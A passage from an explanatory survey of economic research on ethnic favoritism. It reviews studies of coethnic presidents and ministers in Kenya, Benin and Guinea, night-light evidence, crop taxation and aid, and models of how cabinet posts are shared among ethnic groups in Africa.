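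The evidence from Kenya is more disputed. Kramon and Posner (2016), in *Ethnic Favoritism in Education in Kenya*, used surveys of more than 50,000 Kenyans and found that people who had a coethnic president for most of their primary school years completed 0.36 more years of primary school, or about 6 percent. A coethnic president during the secondary school years added 0.12 years of secondary school, or about 12 percent. Having a coethnic president is linked to higher infant survival elsewhere in Africa, but not in Kenya.

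Education ministers also seemed to matter, even though most came from a different group than the president. Each year with a coethnic minister added 0.06 years of primary schooling. Over a whole primary education, that is slightly more than the effect of a coethnic president. But Burgess and colleagues found that ministers of public works brought no extra road money to their coethnics' districts, although vice presidents did under single-party rule. The president may have controlled the road budget more closely than the schools.

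### Favoritism or catching up

*Ethnic favouritism in Kenyan education reconsidered* (Simson and Green, 2019) attributes most of this apparent favoritism to other groups catching up with the Kikuyu. Primary school in Kenya lasted seven years, and later eight, so a group already close to the maximum had little room to improve, while the others could still gain.

An invented example shows how this can mislead researchers who use the standard method. Suppose that Kikuyu children start three years of schooling ahead of Kalenjin children, that the gap shrinks steadily to one year under Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, and that it stays at one year under Moi, a Kalenjin. The average gap is two years under Kenyatta and one year under Moi. A researcher using the standard method would attribute the difference to the presidents and conclude that having a coethnic in office adds half a year of school, even though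 neither group gained on the other while its own member was president.

The real figures follow much the same pattern. In census data, nearly all of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups happened under Kenyatta. When Simson and Green allowed each group's progress to slow in its own way as it neared the maximum, the benefit of a coethnic president fell to about 0.1 years in the census and roughly zero in the surveys. The census estimate also depended heavily on the earliest birth year they included, rising to 0.15 years if they started four years earlier and falling to 0.02 if they started four years later.

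The supply of schools and teachers shows little evidence of favoritism either. During Kenyatta's presidency, the number of school-age children per teacher improved less in the mainly Kikuyu Central province than in any other. Kalenjin districts gained many schools under Moi, but so did Luo and Kamba districts. Local communities also paid for most primary school buildings in the early decades, so a new school does not necessarily show that the president favored an area.

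Kramon and Posner anticipated the objection. Their best reply is a comparison of children who finished school within three years of a change of president, because groups catch up too slowly to matter much in so short a time. Among pupils who had started primary school, those with a coethnic president were 2.5 percentage points more likely to finish around the 1978 transition and 7.8 points more likely around the 2002 transition. The 2002 result is especially useful because power was then returning to the more educated group.

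However, not all of the tests with false dates showed the expected lack of effect. The 2002 transition appeared to raise secondary school completion in the new president's group by 18 percentage points, but a false transition in 1999 appeared to lower it by 17. Such large swings suggest that the samples are too erratic to support firm conclusions about periods of only a few years.

Simson and Green make the stronger case about presidents and primary schools in Kenya. The estimate of 0.36 years is probably much too high, and the true effect may be close to zero. The result for education ministers is somewhat more reliable because ministers changed often and came from many groups. But Kalenjin ministers held the post for 12 of the 16 years from 1970 to 1985, and Kalenjin children were catching up for much of that time.

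The dispute casts less doubt on the other findings. Road spending has no maximum for a district to approach, and the bias toward coethnic districts remains about as large when Burgess and colleagues allow each district its own trend. Franck and Rainer also allow for a trend in each ethnic group, but their trends are linear and can't fully capture progress that slows near a ceiling, so their average for education may also be somewhat too high.

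### Night lights

A ruler can help his group in ways other than roads and schools, and he might favor it in one while neglecting it in another. To capture the overall effect, several economists have used the brightness of each region at night, as recorded by US Air Force weather satellites. Brighter regions tend to be richer, and regions get brighter as their economies grow. The satellites cover nearly every country in the same way, and governments can't falsify the data.

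Night lights don't capture benefits that produce no light, such as better teaching, and they barely register changes in places that are almost completely dark. The satellites' sensors also wear out, so researchers compare regions within the same country and year. Most importantly, the data describe places rather than people. Mobutu's projects in Gbadolite, for example, could have brightened Equateur without helping most of its people.

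In the first worldwide study of this kind, Roland Hodler and Paul Raschky found in 2014 that a leader's region of birth became brighter at night while he was in power. Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026) found the same pattern in *Regional Favoritism*, using new data on lights and birthplaces that covered many more countries and years. The effect was larger in ethnically diverse countries, in countries with undemocratic institutions, and where people had little education.

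A leader may favor the place he grew up in without favoring his ethnic group as a whole. De Luca, Hodler and colleagues (2018), in *Ethnic Favoritism*, therefore looked at whole ethnic homelands, using two maps of where the world's ethnic groups live. The more detailed map has 7,653 regions in 141 countries. Between 1992 and 2013, homelands were 7 to 8 percent brighter at night when a member of the group led the country, which corresponds to about 2 percent more regional output. They were about 10 percent brighter, corresponding to 3 percent more output, than when the leader came from a group with a very different language.

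These estimates rely on the 45 to 52 countries, depending on the map, where power passed between groups during the period. Slightly more than half are in Africa, but De Luca and colleagues found that favoritism was just as common elsewhere. They cite Nawaz Sharif, a Punjabi prime minister of Pakistan, whose government built an expensive highway between Islamabad and Lahore, the capital of Punjab. Homelands were no brighter than usual in the years just before a member of the group took office, so the gains don't seem to continue earlier growth.

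The extra light disappeared within two years after a leader from another group took over. This fits Padró i Miquel's argument that rulers prefer short-lived patronage. It also means that favored regions gained little lasting benefit from their group's years in power.

### Elections and limits on rulers

Democracy seemed to restrain favoritism in Kenya's road building, but other evidence is mixed. Kramon and Posner found that multiparty politics made no difference to presidential favoritism in Kenya's primary schools. Across 18 countries, Franck and Rainer found that neither the type of elections nor the level of democracy explained where favoritism was strongest. De Luca and colleagues found favoritism even in democracies, though it was strongest in countries that mix democratic and autocratic features.

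Part of the explanation may be that democracy has two opposing effects. Elections give a leader more reason to reward his voters, and De Luca and colleagues found evidence that winning elections is one of the motives for favoritism. Courts, parliaments and a free press make it harder for him to favor them. Mueller and Tapsoba (2016), in *Access to Power, Political Institutions and Ethnic Favoritism*, separate the effect of such constraints from that of democracy in general. Across 564 ethnic groups in 130 countries, they found that groups gained economically when they gained political power, except where strong institutions constrained the executive.

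This is consistent with Padró i Miquel's warning that elections alone might leave the mechanism intact. It also suggests why Kenya's roads and schools could differ, since newspapers and members of parliament can easily see where a road goes, but a small bias in schooling is hard to detect even with census data.

### From favoritism to fear

The evidence supports one premise of the fear-of-replacement models: a group can often expect better treatment from a leader of its own than from a leader of another group. It does not show that fear of losing this treatment keeps the leader in power. Franck and Rainer describe two other reasons for favoritism, neither of which requires the leader's supporters to fear a successor. A leader may care about his own people, or he may exchange favors for their support because he understands what they want and trusts them to give that support.

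The findings on democracy don't separate these explanations either. A parliament that prevents discrimination would reduce a president's road bias whether he loved his group or exploited it. Burgess and colleagues assume the fear mechanism in their model and use it to interpret the data, so the fall in bias under democracy doesn't test that mechanism.

The studies also don't measure how much rulers took from their supporters. A district with twice its share of roads may have lost more through taxes and theft than it gained, as the models imply. If it gained more than it lost, its people had a good reason to support the president even if they didn't fear a replacement.

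The night-light figures allow a rough check on how much a ruler could steal from his own supporters because they fear a rival group taking power. If a group's income is 2 percent higher each year under its own leader than under a rival, and Ψ is 1.29 as in the worked example, the ruler could take 1.29 times that difference, or only about 2.6 percent of his supporters' income. If supporting him guaranteed the group's hold on power and removing him meant losing it forever, Ψ would be 9, and he could take 18 percent.

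These numbers are crude because they use a worldwide average that includes many well-governed countries. Still, they suggest that ordinary favoritism can sustain heavy theft only where a group's members expect to be shut out of power for a very long time. If they expect a shorter exclusion, they must fear something worse than losing roads and jobs, such as the reprisals the Krahn expected in Liberia.

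## Whether ordinary members of the ruler's group gain

Whether ordinary members of the ruler's ethnic group gain from his rule depends on the comparison. We can compare them with other groups, with how they would fare under a rival group's ruler, or with how they would fare under an honest government, and writers on ethnic favoritism often confuse the three. The fear-of-replacement model predicts that they do better than other groups and better than they would under a rival, but worse than they would under an honest government.

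In the worked example, members of the ruler's group end up with 7.43 each and members of the rival group with 5.43. Members of the ruler's group would also get 5.43 if a rival ruled, so they have 2 more than the rival group and 2 more than they would have under a rival ruler. These two comparisons are easy to confuse because they give the same number. Members of the ruler's group still have 2.82 less than the 10.25 they would each have under an honest government.

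When the groups differ, the ruler's group's advantage over other groups is a poor measure of what its members would lose if he were replaced. If only the rival group's farmers have planted trees, which raises their switching cost to 3, the ruler's group gets 6.50 and the rival group gets 2.50, a gap of 4. Under a ruler from the rival group, the first group would get 3.78, so its members would lose only 2.72. The rest of the gap exists because the rival group's farmers are easier to tax.

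The difference-in-differences studies can't measure how much a group loses compared with honest government. If every ruler robs every group, the loss exists both before and after each change of ruler, so the comparison doesn't capture it.

### Heavier taxes on the ruler's own farmers

In *Tax Me If You Can*, Kasara (2007) studied the taxes governments collect, whereas most research on favoritism studies the benefits they hand out. Her data cover taxes on cash crops in 50 combinations of country and crop. In much of Africa, individual crops and ethnic groups are each found mainly in one region, so she could match growers to groups. She controlled for the permanent characteristics of each crop in each country, in effect comparing the same growers under coethnic and other rulers.

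Farmers paid higher taxes when the head of state was a coethnic. This contradicts Padró i Miquel's model, in which the rival group always pays more. Taxes were also higher for farmers with few alternatives to the crop they grew, as he would expect, since people who cannot easily switch to another activity are easy to tax. Taxes were lower in democracies.

Kasara explains why farmers in a ruler's home area paid higher taxes by looking at how rulers controlled the countryside. Rulers relied on local intermediaries to keep farmers from supporting other candidates. A ruler knows his home area well, so he can choose reliable intermediaries there and notice when they fail him. He can therefore take more from the majority of people there than he could elsewhere. Crop taxes suit this purpose because they fall on a whole region, and the ruler can't use them to spare or punish particular people.

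Kudamatsu (2007), in *Ethnic Favoritism: Micro Evidence from Guinea*, points out that the study does not deal explicitly with why power passed from one group to another. For example, a boom in a group's crop might have helped one of its members take office and also made the crop more tempting to tax. Higher taxes would then follow coethnic rule without being caused by it.

Even if the finding is right, it doesn't settle whether the farmers were worse off under their own ruler, because the support condition depends on taxes minus patronage. Consider a farmer whose coffee is worth $100 a year at world prices. Under a coethnic ruler, the marketing board pays him $60, a tax of $40. Under a rival ruler, whose agents have a weaker hold on the region, it pays him $70 and he gets no patronage.

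This farmer is better off under his own ruler than under a rival if he receives patronage worth more than $10. Fear of a rival keeps him loyal only if he receives more than that, because removing the ruler would give him a year without taxes. With the discount factor and succession odds from the worked example, the patronage must be worth at least $23. His net loss is then $17 a year under his own ruler, compared with $30 under a rival. If intermediaries keep all the patronage, he is better off under a rival and has no economic reason to fear one.

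### Aid as compensation

Kaplan (2025), in *Resolving the puzzle of "reversed favoritism" in African agriculture*, asks which of a leader's coethnics pay the heavier tax. Many coethnics live outside the leader's region of birth, and people from other groups live in it. Kaplan helped build the *Political Leaders' Affiliation Database* (Bomprezzi, Dreher and colleagues 2025), which records the birthplaces and ethnicities of leaders in 177 countries from 1989 to 2023. Researchers can use such data to separate ethnic ties from regional ones.

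Kaplan combined data on leaders with detailed household surveys to study how rising crop prices affected poverty among farmers. Higher prices should reduce poverty unless someone else keeps the money, but they did not reduce it among farmers who were both the leader's coethnics and residents of his birth region. Kaplan argues that this overlap explains Kasara's result. This is indirect evidence about taxes, since traders as well as governments can keep a price rise from reaching farmers.

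Leaders taxed farmers unfavorably only in regions where people trusted the leaders highly. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reversed favoritism* (2021), Kaplan reported that the farmers knew about the unfavorable taxation and expressed less support for paying tax. An exploratory analysis suggests that they tolerated the taxation because they received development aid.

Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2015) mapped 1,650 Chinese development projects in Africa between 2000 and 2012, along with the birthplaces and ethnic groups of 117 leaders. Leaders' birth regions received substantially more Chinese money than other regions. World Bank aid showed no such pattern, and neither source gave more to areas populated by the leader's ethnic group once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between regions. So Chinese aid may compensate coethnics in the leader's home region, but aid from either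 source is unlikely to do much for coethnics elsewhere.

Exploitation would also be cheaper for the ruler if foreigners paid the compensation. In the coffee example, the ruler has to provide $23 of patronage to maintain a $40 tax. If a donor pays for a clinic worth $23 to the farmer, and the farmer believes he would lose it under a rival, the ruler can keep the whole $40. Dreher, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that rulers in countries with weak institutions can present donors' projects as gifts from the regime. Where voters expect officials to be impartial, they are more likely to credit the donor.

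### Different goods, different winners

If taxes and aid can affect a group in opposite ways, a study of any single good may mislead. Governments can favor people through many goods at once, and in *Who Benefits from Distributive Politics?*, Kramon and Posner (2013) found that the apparent winners from ethnic favoritism in Africa varied markedly with the outcome they examined. They warn against drawing general conclusions from one good, or even a few.

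In Kenya, for example, a study of roads alone would find that presidents strongly favored their coethnics under single-party rule, but a study of infant deaths would find no favoritism. Neither study would show whether the group gained overall. Adding up several benefits would help, but the total would still leave out taxes.

Guinea provides an unusually good natural experiment, though for only one outcome. Its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, a Malinke, died unexpectedly in March 1984. Eight days later a group of army officers seized power, and the most senior of them, a Sousou named Lansana Conté, became president. Kudamatsu argues that Conté's rise had little to do with how the Sousou were faring. Conté had not been politically powerful before the coup, several of the other officers were Malinke or Peulh, and he seems to have owed his rank to his military record.

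Kudamatsu used a 1999 survey that recorded 21,739 births to 5,183 women, and compared babies born to the same mother before and after Conté took power. This removes the effect of lasting differences between families, such as wealth or education. In the raw figures, the share of babies who died in their first year fell by less among the Sousou after he took power (3.6 percentage points) than among everyone else (4.5 points). Comparing only the averages for the whole period would miss this and could suggest favoritism, because 10.2 percent of Sousou babies died in their first year, compared with 12.9 percent of other babies.

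The comparison of siblings at first showed a gain of 2.3 points in majority-Sousou districts relative to other districts. The gain vanished once Kudamatsu allowed each district to have its own trend, which suggests that these districts had already been improving faster. Within districts, Sousou mothers did no better than their neighbors. In another version of the study, based on a 1992–93 survey, Kudamatsu again found no substantial gain for Sousou babies, even though infant deaths were falling rapidly nationwide. The government evidently could save infants but does not seem to have done so mainly for the president's group.

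Kudamatsu doesn't regard the results as conclusive. Some of the many Guineans who had fled under Touré came home after 1984, and the survey could not include mothers who had died.

Even if Conté did not favor his own group, this would not count strongly against the fear-of-replacement model, because Guinea probably didn't meet its conditions. The model requires a ruler who depends on his own ethnic group. Conté depended on an army whose officers came from several groups, and he protected it from the pay cuts that the rest of the public sector suffered. Kudamatsu suggests that a ruler who needs only the army and the capital has little reason to favor his coethnics in the countryside. The similarity between Sousou and several other Guinean languages may also help explain any lack of favoritism. If being Sousou had brought large benefits, outsiders might have learned to pass as Sousou and claimed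 a share.

### Coethnics who live in the wrong place

Whether ordinary people benefit may depend on where they live. Li (2018), in *Ethnic favoritism in primary education in Kenya*, found that having a coethnic president made children more likely to finish primary school only if they lived in a district dominated by their own group. Children from other groups who lived in those districts did not benefit.

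It is hard to keep neighbors from using a school or a road, so some other benefit must be involved. Li argues that this benefit is jobs. If the president's coethnics have better job prospects, parents in his districts expect schooling to help their children find work, so they keep them in class. On this account, part of the extra schooling comes from families hoping for jobs that many of them may never get.

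Simson and Green's objection to other studies of Kenyan schools applies here too. Kalenjin children in Kalenjin districts may have gained under Moi because they were catching up. If Li is right, though, coethnics living outside the favored districts have less to lose when the ruler falls, so under the theory they should be less willing to tolerate his theft.

Some gains near a leader's birthplace do reach workers. Using surveys of businesses in low- and middle-income countries, Asatryan, Baskaran and colleagues (2024) found in *Favoritism and Firms* that after a leader took office, firms near his birthplace sold more, hired more people and paid higher wages. These effects were short-lived and came from government demand for things that have to be produced locally. But the gains depended on living near the leader's birthplace, and many of his coethnics live elsewhere.

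### Rival explanations

Fear of a successor is only one possible reason why people support a coethnic ruler, or at least put up with him. He and his group may care about each other. He may find his own group easier to monitor, both when he chooses local agents and when he checks that favors have won support. Or he may reward only the group's elite. The table compares what each explanation implies for ordinary members of the group.

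| Explanation | Taxes they pay | Patronage they receive | Their loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's ruler | Less than the rival group pays, but more than their patronage is worth | Widely shared, and lost if the ruler falls | Lasts while removing him could bring a rival to power |
| Shared affection | Less than other groups pay | Widely shared, including projects that outlast the ruler | Lasts even if the next ruler would also be a coethnic |
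| Ease of monitoring | More than other groups pay, if agents at home collect more | Goes to people whose support the ruler can check | Strongest where his agents are in control |
| Benefits that stop at the elite | No less than other groups pay | Little or none | Weak, and mostly a matter of obedience |

Kasara's evidence on taxes supports the monitoring explanation. It is hard to reconcile with a ruler being fond of farmers from his own group, and it also contradicts the original fear-of-replacement model. The simplest way to fix that model is to drop the assumption that a ruler can tax both groups equally easily. Fear can then still explain why the farmers stay loyal, provided they receive enough patronage to make up for the extra tax.

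The evidence on patronage gives more support to the fear model. Ethnic homelands soon lose their extra light at night after their leader loses power. A ruler who cared about his group would presumably try to leave it something more durable. However, a ruler who only wanted to pay off his agents might also choose short-lived benefits.

Loyalty is the hardest part to explain. The farmers in Kaplan's study disliked the tax but lived in regions that trusted the leader. Fear doesn't require trust, since people can support a ruler they consider a thief. The combination would make more sense if supporters felt more affection for the leader than he felt for them, and he took advantage of their trust. People may also have credited him with the aid or been reluctant to criticize him to an interviewer.

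These explanations can be true together. A ruler might collect high taxes in his home region because his agents are effective there, while farmers tolerate him because a rival would take away their clinic. The elite explanation is the hardest to reconcile with economic fear, because people who receive nothing have no patronage to lose. They may still fear violence, as ordinary Krahn seem to have done in Liberia under Doe.

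None of the explanations covers a government that favors undecided voters over its own base. *Targeting hunger or votes?* (Duchoslav, Kenamu and Thunde, 2023) finds that after a poor harvest in 2015/16, Malawi's government sent a disproportionate share of food and cash relief to marginal constituencies, rather than relying on its tribal base or giving relief purely according to need. The paper finds no evidence that the strategy worked. Governments in Ghana similarly steered roads financed by the World Bank toward swing districts, while in Zambia the Patriotic Front, which faced weaker checks, directed foreign money to coethnic strongholds, according to Cambridge Blog's *When Elections Meet External Finance* (2026). Coethnics are likely to gain most where the ruler needs their support and faces few constraints on rewarding them for it.

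### The missing measurement

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same households through a change of ruler and record both what they paid and what they received. Existing work mostly covers the benefits, and Persson observes in *Taxation as Patronage Politics?* that few studies have examined what households pay. It also matters who within the group receives the money. Lee (2025) raises this question in *Targeting coethnic voters, elites, or both?*, but that study covers aid allocation in Malawi, and aid is only one part of what households exchange with the state.

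A coffee farmer may lose the most through the marketing board, if it pays him less than the world price minus the cost of transport and processing. Researchers would add other taxes and bribes to this loss, then subtract the value of any public job, clinic or school his family uses. They would have to count what these benefits are worth to the family rather than what they cost the government, because the model predicts that rulers spend more on patronage than it is worth to the people who get it.

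The farmer in the earlier example pays $40 a year under his own ruler and $30 under a rival who gives him nothing. If his ruler's patronage is worth $25, he loses $15 a year under his own ruler and $30 under the rival, as the fear model requires. If it is worth $45, he gains from his ruler, and his support needs no further explanation. If it is worth $5, he is better off under the rival, so something other than economic fear must explain his obedience.

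Any calculation of whether ordinary members gain has to cover households at every income level, since one rich official can raise the average of a hundred poor farmers. It should include at least one occasion when the group gains power and one when it loses it, so that the group's steady progress isn't mistaken for a benefit of holding power. Researchers would also have to ask people whom they expect to rule next, because a farmer who is sure that the next ruler will be a coethnic too has no reason to fear replacing this one.

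## How cabinet posts are shared among ethnic groups

In Padró i Miquel's model, a group that loses power loses all its patronage. Researchers can check this using cabinet appointments, because ministries control jobs, contracts and projects, and governments publish the names of their ministers.

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, traced the ethnicity of about 4,000 ministers who served between independence and 2004 in 15 African countries, which hold about 45 percent of the continent's people. For each year, they compared every ethnic group's share of cabinet posts with its share of the population.

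For each additional percentage point of the population it made up, a group held about 0.77 percentage points more of the cabinet. A group also held about 11 points more when the ruler was one of its members, an extra share called the leadership premium. In an average cabinet of 25, the premium comes to nearly three posts, including the ruler's own.

The pattern was similar for top posts, such as defense, finance and foreign affairs. The premium for these posts was about 21 percentage points, but a typical cabinet had only nine of them, so the ruler's group gained less than one top post besides the ruler's own.

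### Winner-takes-all accounts

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi report in *Supplement to "How Is Power Shared in Africa?"* (2015) that ethnic groups without a single minister made up only 23 percent of the population on average, ranging from 8 percent in Guinea to 50 percent in Liberia. These figures conflict with many writers' description of African politics as a contest in which a "Big Man" captures the state and shares it only with his own people. Under that description, groups out of power would have few ministers, however large they were.

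Even specialists have overestimated how far ethnic groups are excluded from cabinets. Horowitz wrote in 1985 that Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, appointed no member of the Ewe group to his cabinet after 1961. But Francois and colleagues found that Ewe ministers held the finance, health, labor and communications posts between 1962 and 1965. Cameroon's bureaucracy went through an ethnic purge after 1982. In the cabinet, posts moved from the old president's group, the Fulani, to the new president's, the Fang, while the shares of the other groups stayed fairly stable.

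However, a list of ministers leaves out army commanders, security chiefs, the heads of state companies and informal advisers. In Zaire, the CIA reported that nearly all of Mobutu's inner circle came from his home region, yet the estimated leadership premium from 1961 to 2004 is only 7 points in the full cabinet and 21 points in the top posts. A ruler can share out the ministries while keeping his own people in the positions that protect him. The cabinet data are therefore stronger evidence about who gets patronage than about who controls the state.

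### Two threats to the ruler

Francois and colleagues model a ruler who needs support from other groups as well as his own. He prevents rebellion, an armed challenge from outside the government, by bringing enough groups into the government. He also prevents coups, in which people inside the government seize power, by giving them enough patronage.

Each ethnic group has an elite, and each member of the elite brings a fixed number of ordinary followers to whichever side he supports. The ruler can offer posts to as many members of other groups' elites as he likes. He can't govern without the elite of his own group, so he must divide the remaining posts equally among its members.

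**Rebellion.** The chance that a rebellion succeeds equals the share of the population outside the government. War also destroys part of the value of every post, whoever wins. The excluded groups have an alternative, which is to wait. The ruler may die or fall for some unrelated reason, and his successor may include them. Rebellion could bring that change sooner, but there would be less to share afterward. The largest share of the population that the ruler can safely exclude is

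δε(1 − r) / [r(1 − δ)]

where δ is the discount factor, ε is the yearly chance that the ruler falls for an unrelated reason, and r is the fraction of the posts' value that survives a war. With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.115, the ruler can exclude 24 percent of the population if war destroys a tenth of the value. If war destroys only 5.5 percent, he can exclude just 13 percent.

**Coups.** Each year, one insider gets an opportunity to attempt a coup. The ruler doesn't know who it will be, so he has to make loyalty worthwhile for all of them. A member of group j's elite stays loyal if

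x_j ≥ q(x̄_j + F)

On the left, x_j is the patronage the insider receives while someone from another group rules. On the right, q is the chance that a coup succeeds, and x̄_j is the patronage that each member of his group's elite would receive if one of them ruled. F is the private benefit of ruling, which the ruler can't share. A plotter who fails gets no patronage as long as the ruler survives. The insider faces the same payoffs every year, so the discount factor cancels from both sides.

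x̄_j depends on how much group j would have to give the other groups if it ruled, which in turn depends on what those groups could get if they ruled. The model therefore solves simultaneously for what each group receives, much as Padró i Miquel's model solves for the behavior of two rulers. There is only one stable solution as long as the posts are valuable enough to keep all the insiders loyal.

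### Why large groups are cheaper partners

A member of a large group's elite has less to gain from a coup, because he would have to share the posts left over after rewarding partners from other groups with more coethnics. A ruler from a large group needs fewer such partners and so has more posts left over, but not enough to make up for the larger number of people sharing them. Rulers can therefore keep large groups loyal with fewer posts per member.

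Every ruler fills his government with the largest groups first. He adds one or two mid-sized groups if he needs more partners, and the smallest groups hold posts only when one of their own members rules.

In this example, three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of a country's population, and all of them are in the government. The parameter q is 0.35 and F is 1.3, so the private benefit of ruling is worth 1.3 times the average patronage of an elite member.

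| Group's share of the population | Posts when another group leads | Posts when it leads | Points of the cabinet per 1 percent of population, when another group leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.2% | 52.6% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 27.2% | 38.6% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 1.01 |

We can check the coup condition for the middle group. If this group led, it would have 38.6 percent of the posts for 30 percent of the elite, so each member would get 1.29 times the average. Adding the private benefit of 1.3 gives 2.59. A 35 percent chance of that is worth 0.91, the same as each member gets for staying loyal.

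The leader's group gains about 11.5 percentage points in its share of cabinet posts. This premium is the same for every group because every ruler must give the same number of posts to secure a given group's loyalty. It matters most to the smallest group, which loses more than a third of its posts when it loses power, compared with about a fifth for the largest.

A higher private benefit of ruling (F) can lead to a more evenly divided cabinet. If F were zero, each group out of power would get 20.6 percent of the posts regardless of its size, and the ruler's group would keep 58.8 percent. As F rises, plotting becomes more tempting and the ruler has to give away more posts, especially to large groups. At an F of about 1.86, every group's share of posts equals its share of the population, and the ruler's group loses its premium. Above that level, there aren't enough posts to prevent coups.

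### How well the model fits

Francois and colleagues estimated q and F for each country by choosing the values that best fit its actual cabinets. Across the ten countries where they could estimate both reliably, leaving out Liberia, the chance of a successful coup averaged about 35 percent, ranging from 9 percent in Guinea to 77 percent in Ghana, though the Ghana estimate is very imprecise. The leadership premium averaged 9 to 12 points.

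They then compared their model with simpler accounts by calculating how probable the actual cabinets would be under each. The "Big Man" account, in which the ruler's group takes every post, fit worst by far. Random appointment fit better because it produces roughly proportional cabinets, but it can't explain the leadership premium. The closest competitor was what they call "despotism with window dressing", in which the ruler gives every group the same token share per head and keeps a large premium. It fit less well than their model, mainly because large groups got fewer posts per head than small ones. Their model also fit best under both military and civilian rule. For the few democratic years in the data, the tests did not agree on which model fit best.

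These results are good evidence against winner-takes-all accounts, but weaker evidence that fear of coups produced the sharing. The 35 percent figure comes from how rulers distributed posts, not from counts of successful and failed coups. Rulers in the model always prevent coups, so the model has to treat real coups as accidents, and Benin alone had several between 1960 and 1972.

The estimated private benefit is also hard to believe. For a hypothetical country of 20 million people, it implies that the ruler gains little more than $1 million a year, whereas Mobutu allegedly embezzled the equivalent of more than $150 million a year. Francois and colleagues urge extreme caution about the calculation, which depends on a guess that one person in a thousand belongs to the elite. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much rulers steal.

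Liberia does not fit the model at all. Until the 1980 coup, the descendants of freed American slaves held about half of the cabinet posts, although they made up only about 4 percent of the population. In the model, a group's strength depends on its numbers, but this group had foreign support and far greater military and economic resources than its rivals. Proportional sharing should therefore be less likely wherever a small group has a decisive advantage in arms or money.

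Foreign support may have affected other countries too. Francois and colleagues estimate that the fraction of value that would survive a civil war rose by about 5 percent after the Cold War ended, and by about another 5 percent in six former French colonies after France reduced its military role in 1994. According to their simulations, a change of that size would raise the share of the population whose ethnic group has a minister from 76 to 89 percent and cut the ruling group's share of posts from 24 to 14 percent.

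On this account, outside powers made governments less inclusive even when they armed both sides, because rebellion became too destructive to threaten. But the model estimates how destructive a war would be from the number of groups in the cabinet, so the estimates mainly show that cabinets became broader after these dates. Multiparty politics returned to Benin and Kenya around the same time and could also explain the change.

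### Group size and access to power worldwide

In *Ethnic Groups' Access to State Power and Group Size*, Galindo-Silva (2026) studied 575 ethnic groups in 181 countries from 1946 to 2021, using a database that classifies each group's role in central government. Access rose with group size, peaked at roughly 40 percent of the population, and fell among very large groups. A group at the peak was about 30 percentage points more likely to have a place in government than one with 10 percent of the population.

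Galindo-Silva explains this with a model in which one group holds power and decides whether to admit another. If it refuses, the two fight. A larger excluded group is more likely to win and does more damage, which is a reason to admit it. But if the excluded group is very large, the incumbent group is small, so each of its members would have to give up a great deal to share power.

An example with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. Suppose that sharing power gives each incumbent a payoff of 1. Fighting destroys a fraction of the budget equal to 0.6 times the excluded group's share of the population, and holding office helps the incumbents in a fight as much as extra supporters equal to half the population would. Each incumbent's expected payoff is then 0.97 from excluding a group of 10 percent, 0.93 from excluding one of 40 percent, and 1.21 from excluding one of 80 percent.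 The incumbents would therefore risk a war only to exclude the largest group. The model explains the exclusion of very large groups better than that of small ones, which would stay out only if admitting them had some further disadvantage.

This seems to conflict with the African finding that large groups always get into government, partly because Galindo-Silva counts only groups that are excluded or are junior partners. Most large groups lead their governments or are senior partners in them, so the very large groups in this sample are the unusual ones that others have kept out of government or in a junior role.

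Institutions may explain the rest. The inverted U is clear in countries with a long history of open competition for the top office. Elsewhere, larger groups mostly had more access. Galindo-Silva argues that incumbents in these more closed systems can admit a large group without giving up much power, because a formal place in government brings the group little real influence. If so, a proportional cabinet in an autocracy may mean that cabinet posts carry little power. Rulers also sometimes shut out groups large enough to fight, even at the risk of civil war, as discussed below.

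### What a minister's group receives

Ministers' influence can be judged partly by whether their home regions benefit. Widmer and Zurlinden (2022), in *Ministers in Favoritism Too*, collected the birthplaces of all cabinet members in 36 African countries from 2001 to 2015. Babies were less likely to die when the health minister came from their region, and the benefit was greatest for rural mothers and those with no education. Mothers there also had better access to health care when they gave birth. Other important ministers had a smaller effect.

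An earlier version of the study, Widmer and Zurlinden's *Born in the Right Place?* (2019), found that health ministers' home regions also received more World Bank health aid. The extra aid did not explain the fall in deaths, so the ministers must have helped in other ways.

In *Favoritism by the Governing Elite*, Asatryan, Baskaran and colleagues found that ministers' birthplaces were about 9 percent brighter at night, mostly because of a large effect in Africa. In *Who Benefits?* (2021), Beiser-McGrath, Müller-Crepon and Pengl studied ethnicity instead of birthplace in 22 African countries. They found that infants were more likely to survive in districts where many people shared an ethnicity with members of the government.

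The most detailed evidence comes from Benin. *Ethnic Favoritism: Winner Takes All or Power Sharing?* (André, Maarek and Tapo, 2018) uses the opening dates of public primary schools in the country's 77 districts between 1960 and 2004. All but four of these districts had a majority ethnic group, and 15 of the 16 education ministers came from a different group than the president who appointed them. The researchers could therefore separate the minister's influence from the president's.

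When a new group took over the education ministry, its districts got extra schools equal to 45 to 84 percent of their yearly average. The districts of the previous minister's group lost schools. Ministers of health, public works, justice and three other departments had no such effect on schools, so each minister seems to have controlled only his own department. Kenya's education ministers also seemed to help their coethnics, as described above.

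A new president had the opposite effect. School construction in his group's districts fell relative to other districts, mostly because the others got more. André, Maarek and Tapo suggest that an insecure president spent money on groups that might overthrow him and took his own group's support for granted. This happened mainly before 1972, a period for which the data include only three changes in the president's ethnic group, so the result could easily reflect something peculiar to those three. Under Kérékou's dictatorship, from 1972 to 1990, the president's group got neither more schools nor fewer.

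Sharing power this way is still wasteful, because one group may get too many schools and too few clinics while its neighbor has the reverse. Ministers could fix this by trading projects, but the sudden shifts in school building suggest that they didn't, perhaps because they couldn't trust one another to keep a bargain. After Benin became a democracy in 1991, the ethnicity of the education minister and the president no longer affected where schools opened.

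Ministers may also favor their home areas without any ethnic bargain. Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca found that jobs grew faster in the home towns of ministers in German state governments, apparently because the ministers were attached to those places. In Africa, Widmer and Zurlinden found signs of ethnic motives, but not of short-term electoral ones. In *Ethno-political favoritism in maternal health care service delivery*, Theisen, Strand and Østby (2020) found that electoral competition affected how much a government's coethnics benefited, so elections may matter more for some services than others.

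### Fair shares for elites and exploitation of everyone else

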